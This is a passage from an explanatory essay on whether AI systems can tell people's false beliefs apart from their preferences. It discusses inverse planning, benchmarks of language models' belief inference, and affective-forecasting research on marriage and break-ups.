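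This is a reasonable way to predict what she will do next, because it doesn't depend on an assumption that may be false. But it is much less useful for correcting her mistakes. If the shop's records showed that nearly all such customers were honest, the robot couldn't calculate how far to revise the value of an immediate refund, because it has no separate estimate of her suspicion to replace.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

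When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that an AI couldn't use this method to find out what people want.

One approach explains behaviour by combining a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each thing, with a planner, which covers everything that turns those wants into actions, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and biases. It assumes, in the AI's favour, that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help. An explanation fits if its planner and reward function together produce that behaviour.

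Without a preference for simplicity, any reward function fits a person's behaviour. Ben might want only to be covered in custard, but have a planner that ignores this wish and makes him do what he does. An AI that has to act without knowing the reward function also can't guard against the worst cases. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any course of action, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

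They then measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- The person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, and is perfectly rational.
- The person always hates what they are doing, and always picks the action they hate most.

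To see why these are short, take any explanation of Ben's behaviour, however good. Running its planner on its reward function produces his behaviour, so a few extra lines of code turn a program for the explanation into a program for the behaviour. A few more lines turn that into an absurd explanation, for example by giving a reward of 1 for whatever the behaviour program does and 0 for anything else. If K is the length of the shortest program, then:

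K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c

Here c is the length of the few extra lines. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the absurd ones.

A good explanation also has an equally simple opposite, which we get by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back before planning. This adds almost nothing to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged. If the good explanation is that Ben wants tuna and misread the label, the opposite one is that he wants to avoid tuna and plans as if he wanted it. An AI that accepted the second explanation would try to keep tuna away from him.

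The proof depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the good explanation is a single character and every other explanation is very long. Mindermann and Armstrong rule out such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which simple steps such as reversing a sign take little code, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

They also argue, without proving it, that good explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. For instance, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a good explanation would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The claim that good explanations are more complex seems plausible to me, but the main result doesn't depend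 on it. Even if the good explanation were among the simplest, it would be only about as simple as the absurd ones and its own opposite, so we still couldn't identify it by its simplicity. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

People still work out what others want every day, and they often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that they couldn't have got from observation alone, which is where the term "normative assumption" comes from. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will let us infer what someone wants. Designers of working inference systems have to build in some of these assumptions.

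An AI needs assumptions about ordinary people as well as a rule against absurd explanations. It would be easy to tell it that people don't plan to get what they least want, which would rule out the custard and the opposite explanation. But that rule wouldn't help with Ines and Omar, since each of them has sensible wants and pursues them competently.

How the designer separates beliefs from preferences also determines what counts as a correction. *Oracle AI*, a short forum post, suggests that an AI which only answers questions could be made safer by telling it to make people's beliefs more accurate while leaving their values almost unchanged. But the AI could describe Ines as someone who is exactly right about the match and just enjoys dinner far more after a win. It could then obey its instructions without correcting her mistake. The post treats the usefulness of such a rule as a reason to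 suspect that beliefs and values will be hard to separate.

### What else could an AI look at?

The obvious approach is to ask people what they believe. If Omar says the chance of a win is 50%, the AI can divide 0.8 and 0.2 by 0.5 to recover his values, 1.6 and 0.4. Economists usually prefer to infer beliefs from choices. Baccelli explains that this is partly because they want the beliefs that people are ready to act on. But the decision theorist Robert Nau thinks we have no alternative to what he calls "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

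Asking people what they believe introduces the normative assumption that their stated belief guided their choice. Suppose H says that the relationship would raise the chance of happiness by 0.5, but says this out of loyalty and really acts on a figure of 0.25. If H's behaviour shows that the relationship's total value to H is 5, the AI will infer that happiness is worth 10 to H (5 ÷ 0.5), when it is worth 20 (5 ÷ 0.25). It would then give too little weight to happiness in every later decision.

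The AI could also ask what people would choose if the chances were different. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add these hypothetical preferences to the evidence from actual choices. Ines would be indifferent between the two bets if the chance of a win were 0.5. Omar would be indifferent at 0.2, because 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.8 × 0.4, so the AI could infer that he values dinner four times as much after a win. His actual bets also favour a win by four to one, so his tastes account for the whole difference and he must think the chances are even.

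This assumes that people's tastes are the same in imagined choices as in real ones, which is easier to accept when the choice is about dinner than when it is about marriage. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* raises a more technical objection, that the 1983 method relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The paper also develops another method, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee one.

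Baccelli concluded in 2015 that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. Some decision theorists had looked for an exception in cases where people can affect what happens. If Omar could help the team by cheering, how loudly he cheered would be evidence of how much he wants it to win, but it would also depend on how much he thinks cheering helps. In 2019, Baccelli argued that choices can sometimes identify beliefs even when people have no such influence, and that the problem is less severe for people who don't follow the expected-value rule.

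### Reactions to news

If Ben picks up a can and puts it back when somebody tells him it contains anchovies, he probably wanted something else. His reaction helps separate a false belief from a preference because the news leaves him in no doubt about what is in the can. News that only changes how likely he thinks anchovies are may not help at all.

Suppose Ines and Omar hear that the home team's goalkeeper is injured, and both think such news is twice as likely before a defeat as before a win. Ines's odds on a win fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so she now favours the bet on a win by 2:1. Omar's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, but he still values dinner four times as much after a win, so he also favours that bet by 2:1. Their bets have changed by the same amount, so they still match.

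The AI could distinguish Ines from Omar by telling both that the chance of a win is exactly 0.3, provided they believed it. Ines would change her bet and Omar wouldn't. This test relies on the normative assumption that the news changes people's beliefs but not their preferences. The assumption fails for someone like the wine drinker who stopped enjoying a cheap wine once she learned to recognise its fault.

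*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* uses much richer evidence. People choose plans that specify what they will do and how they will bet for each thing they might observe. Some bets would leave a person equally well off whatever happened. For Omar, such a bet would have to pay more after a defeat, to make up for the gloom. In this theory, an observer can identify these bets from the pattern of a person's choices and use them to work out a unique set of beliefs. But H won't make nearly enough choices about one relationship for an AI to use this method.

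### Regret and brain data

If Ben opens the can and groans, that is good evidence that he expected tuna. Regret is less informative when luck is involved. If the home team wins despite its 0.3 chance, Ines gets her dinner and has no regrets, although her belief was badly wrong. If the team loses, she and Omar both miss dinner, and both may regret their choices, even though his was right for him. An AI that uses regret as evidence has to assume that a person's feelings afterwards show what they wanted beforehand, and has to separate mistakes from bad luck.

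Mindermann and Armstrong consider Alice, who has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely from the cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she is winning. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that she is losing. Both explanations predict that she calls, although they disagree about whether she wants to win and whether she thinks she will.

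We could tell the two explanations apart if we could see the reasoning in her head. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

But this works only if we know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. In a computer program, a label such as "chance of winning" might be misleading, and brains don't have labels. Armstrong suggests testing each label by what it predicts. That would help, but some of the predictions will be about what Alice does, which depends on what she wants as well as what she believes. We could also watch her play when she can see Bob's cards. If she still calls with the better hand, she probably wants the money, assuming she has understood the cards and wants the same thing in both games.

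## How well can algorithms infer beliefs and preferences together?

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, but they hoped that data combined with a few assumptions about people could. Bayesian inverse planning is one way to try. It mainly assumes that people mostly do what would get them what they want if their beliefs were true, so a program can work backwards from their actions to the beliefs and preferences that would make those actions sensible.

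### Weighing explanations of a walk

The designer lists possible combinations of beliefs and preferences, and gives each one a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before the person does anything. The program works out what someone with each combination would probably do. It then observes an action, and multiplies the probability of each combination by the chance that someone with that combination would have acted this way. Finally, it rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols:

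P(beliefs, preferences | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, preferences) × P(beliefs, preferences)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". After many actions, most of the probability goes to the combinations that kept predicting what the person did.

People don't always choose the option they think is best, so the program also needs a rule for how often they choose another. The usual rule makes the chance of an action *a* proportional to e^(α × EU(a)), where EU(a) is the action's expected value given the person's own beliefs. If α is 0, people choose at random. The larger α is, the more often they choose the action they think is best.

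*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applied this method to people walking around a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. In one scene, someone takes a longer route than necessary to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the calculation. Kofi gets a utility of 10 from his favourite food and 6 from the other. The short route takes him straight to the café. The long route takes him to the noodle shop with no penalty, but going on from there to the café subtracts 2. The program sets α to 1 and treats all four combinations as equally likely. Kofi takes the long route.

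| Kofi's favourite | Does he think the noodle shop is open? | Chance that he takes the long route | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | Yes | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Noodles | No | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Café | Yes | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Café | No | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

If Kofi prefers noodles and thinks the shop is open, he expects 10 from the long route and 6 from the short one, so he almost certainly takes the long one. In the other three cases he expects 2 less from the long route than from the short one, so he would take it only by a slip. Seeing him take the long route once therefore raises the probability that he prefers noodles from 0.5 to 0.82, even though he ended up at the café.

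A program that assumed Kofi knew the shop was closed would keep only the two rows marked "No". The long route is equally unlikely in both, so the program would learn nothing about his tastes and would have to treat the walk as a slip. In Evans and colleagues' program, too, how much the walker valued noodles affected the explanation only if the walker believed the shop was open.

The result also depends on the prior probabilities. If there is a large "closed" sign on the noodle shop, the designer might assign a probability of only 0.1 to Kofi thinking it is open. After the same walk, the probability that he prefers noodles then rises to 0.63 instead of 0.82. When two combinations of beliefs and preferences predict the same actions, as they do for Ines and Omar, observation never changes their relative probabilities, which depend only on the designer's prior.

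### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues also allowed for temptation. Many people prefer 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30. To represent this, the program divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts the future. Someone who doesn't foresee giving in to temptation takes the short route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, while someone who foresees this takes the long route to avoid the shop. The program therefore has to account for the possibility that the long walk came from a false belief about the noodle shop, a plan to avoid temptation, or a slip.

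To test the program, the researchers asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 31 people wrote explanations of the walk that ended at the doughnut shop, and 40 others explained the long walk past the closed noodle shop. Nobody told them whether the walker was well informed. For each walk, the program's three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same as people's. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had already seen the walker choose the café twice. They rated temptation highest.

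Another 50 people saw three trips by the same walker, who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker really preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. This similarity is weak evidence that the program matches human judgement, because 54% is close to an even split. The paper reports a margin of error of 7 points either way, but the standard formula gives about 14 for 50 yes-or-no answers.

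Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, made a more precise comparison. In their example, a student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food, even though the Mexican truck wasn't there, and that he had wrongly expected to find it behind the building.

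The researchers' program made the same inference. It tracked what the student could see from each position, how this would change his beliefs, and where he would go next. Across 73 scenes, its estimates of what the student wanted correlated at 0.91 with the participants' estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for his beliefs was 0.78.

A version of the program that assumed the student's beliefs were always true had, as expected, roughly zero correlation with people's judgements about his beliefs. Its correlation with their judgements about what he wanted was also lower, at 0.72 compared with 0.91 for the full program. Allowing for false beliefs therefore helps a program infer preferences, which is useful even if we don't care about the beliefs themselves. A simple rule based only on the direction in which the student moved did about as well as the full program on beliefs,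 at 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires.

Some later programs still leave out false beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a program that lists every combination of a goal and a starting situation, then updates the weight of each combination after every action a person takes. The program assumes that the person knows everything about their surroundings, which makes the calculation smaller but means it can never infer that the person is mistaken.

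In another of Baker and colleagues' experiments, participants couldn't see where three food carts were, but they knew which food the walker liked best and could watch him search. From this they worked out where the carts probably were, and the program's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs. An AI that sees someone do something odd should likewise consider, before correcting them, that they may know something it doesn't. Kofi might have taken the long route because he knew the noodle shop had reopened that morning.

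All these results measure how well the programs' inferences agree with those of human observers. The walkers were imaginary, so there were no real beliefs or preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues said that later research should prioritise finding a better standard. Human observers are reasonable judges of why someone walks to a particular place for lunch, but they may be poor judges of why someone wants to marry.

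### Learning how someone thinks the controls work

Kofi and the student were wrong about where things were, but H is wrong about what a relationship would do. That is closer to misunderstanding the controls of a machine. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) introduces a program that infers this kind of mistake.

The program first observes a person attempting tasks whose goals it has been given. It looks for a set of rules about what each action does that would make the person's choices sensible. It can then use these rules to infer the person's goals in tasks where it hasn't been given them. In one simulation, a user moved around a grid with scrambled buttons, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed the user knew what the buttons did, inferred the wrong goals. It inferred the goals accurately when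 given the rules that the program had learned.

The program must be given the person's goals in several tasks. With only one task, every action would fit the assumption that the person thinks any button leads straight to the target. With several different targets, the person would have to think the same button leads to all of them, which rules this explanation out. The researchers also tried learning the goals and the mistaken rules at the same time. This did better than chance but much worse than learning the rules first, a gap they linked to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

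They then tested the program on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed. The program found that their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. To help a player, the program worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go next, then chose the control that would actually take it there.

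With this help, players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. They also felt more in control. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft is probably easier to land. The study only compared the help with no help, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from inferring the players' beliefs correctly. The researchers also couldn't check the inferred beliefs against the players' real ones.

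To use this method for H, an AI would need to watch H in situations where it already knows what H wants. Suppose H clearly wants to get on with a flatmate and keeps buying them expensive presents, which only embarrass them. The AI could infer that H overestimates what presents do for people, and allow for this when H starts buying presents for a new partner. This works only if H has the same belief in both situations. Reddy and colleagues assumed that a player's beliefs about the controls stayed constant, which is a safer assumption for beliefs about a game than for beliefs about love.

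### Asking people what they know

Researchers can also ask people about their beliefs directly, as economists have done for health insurance. A person's choice of plan depends on both their beliefs about what it covers and their preferences about risk, so mistaken beliefs about coverage can look like a dislike of risk.

Suppose Maya pays an extra 600 dollars a year for an insurance plan that covers everything. A cheaper plan would leave her with a one-in-ten chance of a 3,000-dollar bill, an average loss of 300 dollars. If she knows this, she is paying twice the average loss, so she must dislike risk a good deal. But if a survey shows that she thinks the chance is one in five, she expects to lose 600 dollars on average, and the extra payment makes sense even if she doesn't mind risk. An AI that knew the true chance but ignored her mistake would keep buying her the full cover, while one that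 knew about the mistake might choose the cheaper plan.

Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, combined records of real plan choices and medical claims with a survey of what consumers knew. Including the survey measures meaningfully lowered their estimates of how much people dislike risk. They also estimated how much consumers would lose from being exposed to risk under a different menu of plans. In the 2013 working-paper version, this loss was more than twice as large when they left the survey measures out, so an official who inferred preferences from choices alone would have overestimated the harm.

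Some of this difference comes from hassle costs, which the survey also measured, rather than from false beliefs. Someone who avoids a plan because of the paperwork may be well informed. This is still stronger evidence than the food trucks, because real people were spending their own money. But the same approach may not work for H, because researchers can check whether someone knows what a plan covers, while nobody can specify the correct answer for how happy H will be.

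### Robots that notice a mistake

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) applies these ideas to people who are wrong about where objects are. Its robot keeps one record of where things are and another of where it thinks a person believes they are. If an object is too far from every object of the same kind in the person's record, the robot counts the person as mistaken about it. A language model then selects the objects that matter for what the person is doing, and the robot tells the person only about those. Someone making tea, for example, may need to hear that the kettle has moved but not that the umbrella has.

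The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) waits even longer and says nothing about a false belief until the belief stops the person from finishing a task. In the paper's example, David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, so the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him.

Both robots follow something like the modest rule of correcting only the beliefs that matter to a choice. They have an easier job than an AI advising H, because they can see where the apple is and David obviously wants it. If David wanted the apple only because he wrongly believed it would cure his headache, neither kind of correction would help.

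Language models let researchers apply inverse planning to written stories as well as to movements on a grid. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to find a character's beliefs and goals in a story. Its instructions define a belief as someone's understanding of the world or of other people, and exclude any "subjective attitude towards things". Anything a character has been trying to do counts as a goal. These definitions are sensible, but they are normative assumptions, and they leave no obvious place for a belief that something would be wonderful. H's belief about the relationship is partly of that kind.

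### Can a language model tell what a user falsely believes?

Most people now ask AIs for help in words, so an AI often has to recognise a false belief in what they write. This is simplest when the user states the belief outright. Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested 24 language models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs, according to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4o, correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones, compared with 84.8% and 71.5% for older models.

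When a user wrote "I believe that...", the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and the older models were 38.6% less likely. They corrected the false belief instead of accepting that the user held it. When the belief was somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that...", accuracy fell by only 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones.

The small drop for Mary suggests that the newer models could keep a belief separate from the facts, but tended not to for the person they were talking to. Correcting a user is often helpful, but an AI also needs to keep track of what the user believed, because the belief explains the request. If H says "I believe this relationship will make me happy" and the AI only notes that it won't, the AI may conclude that H wants the relationship for some other reason.

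*BASIS*, the benchmark of hidden misconceptions, is a harder test because the user never states the mistake. It also covers newer models. Its 390 cases come from software engineering, education, culture and personal preferences. In one, a cook who is used to instant miso tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. InternLM, one of the models tested, suggested adding egg yolk or cornflour to make the paste mix. GPT-5 recognised the cook's mistake and explained a better way to use the paste.

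*BASIS* compares two ways of asking a model for help. In one, the model sees the request and tries to help. In the other, the researchers also tell it to work out what the user believes and use this in its answer. The table gives the average solution score across the four subjects.

| Model | Just asked to help | Told to infer the belief | Told to infer the belief, with ten turns of conversation |
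|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |

Telling the models to use the user's belief helped all three on average, though Claude-Sonnet-5 did slightly worse on personal preferences. The gain doesn't seem to come merely from thinking for longer, since GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 26.0 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step but didn't mention the user's beliefs. The conversation helped much more than the instruction. On describing the user's belief, the three models scored between 46 and 56 with no conversation, and between 66 and 69 with the instruction and ten turns of conversation.

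These models can often work out a user's false belief if they have enough evidence, but they don't reliably use it unless someone tells them to. Records of programmers working with AI agents show a similar problem. About 47% of the programmers' instructions were incomplete or incorrect, and the agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Training on invented conversations helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, improve its solutions by 8 to 11 points in each subject when it had ten turns of conversation to read.

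The scores may be unreliable because a language model invented the users' beliefs and requests, and Qwen3.8-27B, also one of the models tested, did the marking. Human experts agreed with 83% to 87% of its marks on a sample of 300. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra wasn't tested and may do better.

A more serious limitation is that every user in the benchmark is mistaken. A model could do well by always assuming that the user is wrong, and the scores wouldn't measure how often it would wrongly assume this about a user who was right. If H had good reasons for expecting to be happy, an AI that always looked for a mistake could talk H out of a good relationship.

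### When the program assumes the wrong mistake

*BASIS* also gave models a description of a different user's beliefs, and the models' solutions were worse on average than with no description. Attributing the wrong false belief to someone can therefore be worse than ignoring their beliefs.

The same problem affects inverse planning. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared programs that correctly modelled the kind of error a simulated person made with programs that modelled only random slips. Modelling the wrong kind of error harmed the inferences far more than the errors themselves did. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a much larger one further away. A program that models them as having seen both will infer that they value the nearby reward nearly as much as the larger one.

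*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies programs that are wrong about which options a person could have chosen. In its example, a shopper buys the product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A program that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst for them of all the options the program thinks they had, so the program learns the opposite of their preferences. Some mistakes about the options do less harm than others, and the paper suggests that designers who are unsure should lean towards those.

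Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small, carefully chosen error in a program's model of a person can make its estimate of their preferences wrong by any amount. They also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the estimate is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those assumptions, a more accurate model of human psychology would reliably lead to better estimates of what people want.

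H's case shows how a small error about a belief can cause either a small or a large error about a preference. Suppose H's behaviour shows that the hope of happiness adds 5 to the value of the relationship. To find out how much H values happiness, the AI divides 5 by how much H thinks the relationship would raise the chance of it. If H believes the increase is 0.49 and the AI estimates that belief as 0.5, the AI gets 10 instead of 10.2, which hardly matters. But if H believes it is 0.02 and the AI estimates 0.01, an error of the same size, the AI gets 500 instead of 250. As the AI's estimate of the belief approaches zero, its estimate of the preference grows without limit.

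A program can't detect every error of this kind by checking how well its explanation fits the person's behaviour. Suppose Kofi took the long route because roadworks had blocked the short one. The designer didn't think of roadworks, so none of the four combinations includes them. The program still assigns a probability of 0.73 to the theory that Kofi wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, because the four probabilities have to add up to one. That theory also predicted what he did with probability 0.98, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. The program could find out about the roadworks by asking him why he went that way.

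## Could an AI know that a relationship will not bring the happiness expected of it?

So far we have assumed that H is wrong about the relationship. To establish this, an AI would need evidence that people misjudge how relationships will make them feel, that H is misjudging this one, and that H wanted it for the sake of happiness.

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. A forecast can be wrong about whether an event will feel good or bad, which emotions it will bring, how strong they will be, or how long they will last. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, but they often misjudge how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last.

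This already counts against our invented figures for H, in which the relationship slightly lowers the chance of happiness. People do make that kind of mistake, but an AI should require much stronger evidence to conclude that H has made it than to conclude that H is exaggerating.

### What newlyweds expect and what they get

Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared forecasts with outcomes in the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual survey of the same people. Between 1991 and 2004, participants rated their current satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted how satisfied they would be in five years. Neither question mentioned marriage or any other event.

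The researchers compared the forecast people gave at their first interview after an event with their actual satisfaction five to six years after the event. Some people are always hopeful, so the researchers measured both figures against the same person's answers from more than three years before the event. They also adjusted for age, because young people tend to be too optimistic about their lives in general and older people too pessimistic.

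| Event | Change people predicted | Actual change | Error | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −0.617 | +0.017 | −0.634 | 1% level |
| Unemployment | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 | 1% level |
| Disability | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 | 10% level |
| Marriage | +0.202 | +0.069 | +0.134 | 10% level |
| Separation | +0.045 | −0.001 | +0.046 | None |
| Divorce | +0.104 | −0.035 | +0.139 | None |

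Widowed people made by far the largest error. They expected to be much less satisfied in five years, but by then their satisfaction had returned to where it started. Newlyweds overestimated their future satisfaction. In the first year of marriage it was 0.345 above its earlier level. They expected it to remain 0.202 above that level, but it ended up only 0.069 above.

Odermatt and Stutzer describe such errors with a single number, α, which measures how far people expect to go on feeling as they do now:

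forecast = (1 − α) × later satisfaction + α × present satisfaction

If α is 0, the forecast is perfect, and if α is 1, people expect no change. For newlyweds α is 0.483, since 0.517 × 0.069 + 0.483 × 0.345 comes to 0.202. On average, they failed to foresee about half of the decline.

Armstrong said that a preference can be factually wrong because the person imagines a lasting satisfaction that they wouldn't feel. These newlyweds seem to fit his description, but the evidence that they misjudged their future happiness is weak. The error of 0.134 is small on a scale from 0 to 10, and if newlyweds forecast accurately, chance would still produce an error at least this large up to one time in ten. Among people who gave both a forecast and a later answer, the error was about a third as large.

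Mood at the time of the wedding could also explain some of it, since a burst of optimism might lead someone both to marry and to make a rosy forecast. With unemployment, gloominess might likewise lead to both job loss and a pessimistic forecast. The researchers could check for this by looking at 358 people who lost their jobs because their workplace closed, not because they were gloomy. These people were too pessimistic by 0.494 points, so gloominess that leads to job loss can't explain the error. The same check isn't possible for marriage, because no comparable outside event makes people marry regardless of their mood.

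A study of more than 30,000 people in the same survey looked at how often they felt happy, sad, anxious or angry in the five years before and after such events. Between 2007 and 2019, 4,399 of them moved in with a partner and 3,731 got married. According to the headline of PsyPost's *Major romantic relationship events affect our psychological well-being much less*, the effects were smaller than people would intuitively assume.

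### A mistake about the world or about oneself

Newlyweds can be too optimistic because they underestimate the chance of divorce or how much they will get used to being married, a process psychologists call adaptation.

To separate the two causes, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people whose situation hadn't changed after five years. Widowed people who hadn't remarried had still been too pessimistic, by 0.627 points. Remarriage can't explain their error, so they had probably underestimated how far they would adapt. Among people who stayed married, the excess optimism was smaller and no longer statistically significant, so the cause of the newlyweds' error is less clear.

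The risk of divorce is a fact about the world, and an AI could look up the rate for couples like this one. Odermatt and Stutzer treat the other cause, adaptation, as a change in preferences, because the same circumstances come to matter less to the person. Someone who doesn't foresee adaptation has a false belief about what they themselves will want. An AI could therefore miss this error even if it got every fact about H's partner right.

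All these forecasts came from people who had already married, whereas H is only hoping for a relationship. A 1998 study by Gilbert and colleagues is closer to H's case. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) report that single people in that study predicted how happy they would be six months after falling in love, and their predictions matched the happiness of people who had been in a relationship for six months. This is evidence against the view that H must be deluded. However, the study compared two different groups, and the second couldn't include relationships that had ended within six months.

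### Life without the partner

H could be right about how happy the relationship will make them and still overvalue it, because its value depends on how much better it is than being alone. Someone who wrongly expects to be miserable alone will value even a mediocre partner too highly.

Gilbert and colleagues also found an error of this kind. People who had never been through a break-up expected to be less happy about two months after one than people who had been through one actually were at that point.

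*Mispredicting distress following romantic breakup* (Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues, 2008) followed 69 first-year students at Northwestern University who had been dating someone for at least two months. Every two weeks, the students predicted how they would feel at various times if the relationship ended within the next two weeks. Over six months, 26 of the relationships ended, and those students then reported how they actually felt.

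The students overestimated how distressed they would be after a break-up, but they were roughly right about how quickly they would recover. On a scale from 1 to 7, the distress they predicted two weeks before the break-up was reported was 0.79 points higher than what they first felt. Ten weeks later, the gap was still 0.64 points. Their actual distress fell by about 0.07 points a week, roughly the rate they had predicted.

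Students who were much less in love than average were about right in predicting their distress, as were the 14 who ended the relationship themselves. Students who were much more in love than average overestimated their distress by 1.08 points, the seven who described the decision as mutual by 1.10, and the five whose partners left them by 1.89. Students who thought they were unlikely to start a new relationship soon were also badly wrong.

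With groups this small, the exact figures mean little, and some students may have played down their distress to avoid looking rejected. But it is plausible that the people most in love are the worst at predicting how they would feel without their partner. If so, H's strong feelings are a reason to check what H expects to happen if the relationship doesn't work out.

One explanation for why people mispredict their feelings is that they overlook their ability to cope, a tendency psychologists call immune neglect. Hoerger (2012) looked for direct evidence of it in *Coping strategies and immune neglect in affective forecasting* by asking 325 young adults to predict, report and later recall their reactions to Valentine's Day. People also tend to think only about the event and forget that they will still have friends, exams and weekends.

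### Did people answer the question they were asked?

Some of the apparent error may come from how researchers word their questions. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suggested in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people asked how they will feel in general after an event may think they are being asked how they will feel about the event.

Suppose a researcher asks Tom how happy he will be in general a month after a break-up, on a scale from 1 to 7. He takes this to mean how he will feel about the break-up, and says 2. A month after the break-up, the researcher asks how happy he is in general, and he says 5, because his exams went well and he has made some new friends. If the researcher had asked how he felt about the break-up, he would have said 2. The study records an error of three points, even though Tom accurately predicted how he would feel about the break-up.

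This could explain some of Eastwick and colleagues' result. They averaged two statements, one about being happy in general and one about being extremely upset that the relationship had ended. The second mentions the break-up whether people answered before or after it, so Tom's misunderstanding shouldn't affect it, but it could affect the first. We can't tell from the average how much of the error came from each.

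Wilson and Gilbert (2013) rejected the criticism in *The impact bias is alive and well*. The impact bias is their name for the tendency to overestimate how much events will affect us. They objected that Levine and colleagues' survey of earlier research left out many studies that contradicted it, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and pooled experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same even when they excluded and recoded results as their critics recommended.

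They also disagreed about timing. According to Wilson and Gilbert, Levine and colleagues accepted that people may overestimate how long their feelings last, but thought earlier research had exaggerated how much people misjudge the initial strength of those feelings. The students' break-ups fit the opposite pattern, since their whole error was about how strong their feelings would be at first.

The German survey is useful here because its questions didn't mention any event, so Tom's misunderstanding can't easily explain the large error that widowed people made. But respondents always rated their present satisfaction just before forecasting their future satisfaction, so they may have slightly adjusted their first answer to produce the second. Odermatt and Stutzer reply that this should have produced similar errors after every event that affected satisfaction, and it didn't.

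An AI would probably ask H the same sort of question, so its wording matters. If H says "I'd be so happy with them", H may mean that the relationship would be a source of joy, not that H's life as a whole would be happy. An AI that took this as a forecast about H's whole life could wrongly conclude that H has a false belief. It should ask separately about the joy H expects from the relationship and how happy H expects life as a whole to be, and use the same wording to ask what H expects life to be like without the relationship.

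### From the average to one couple

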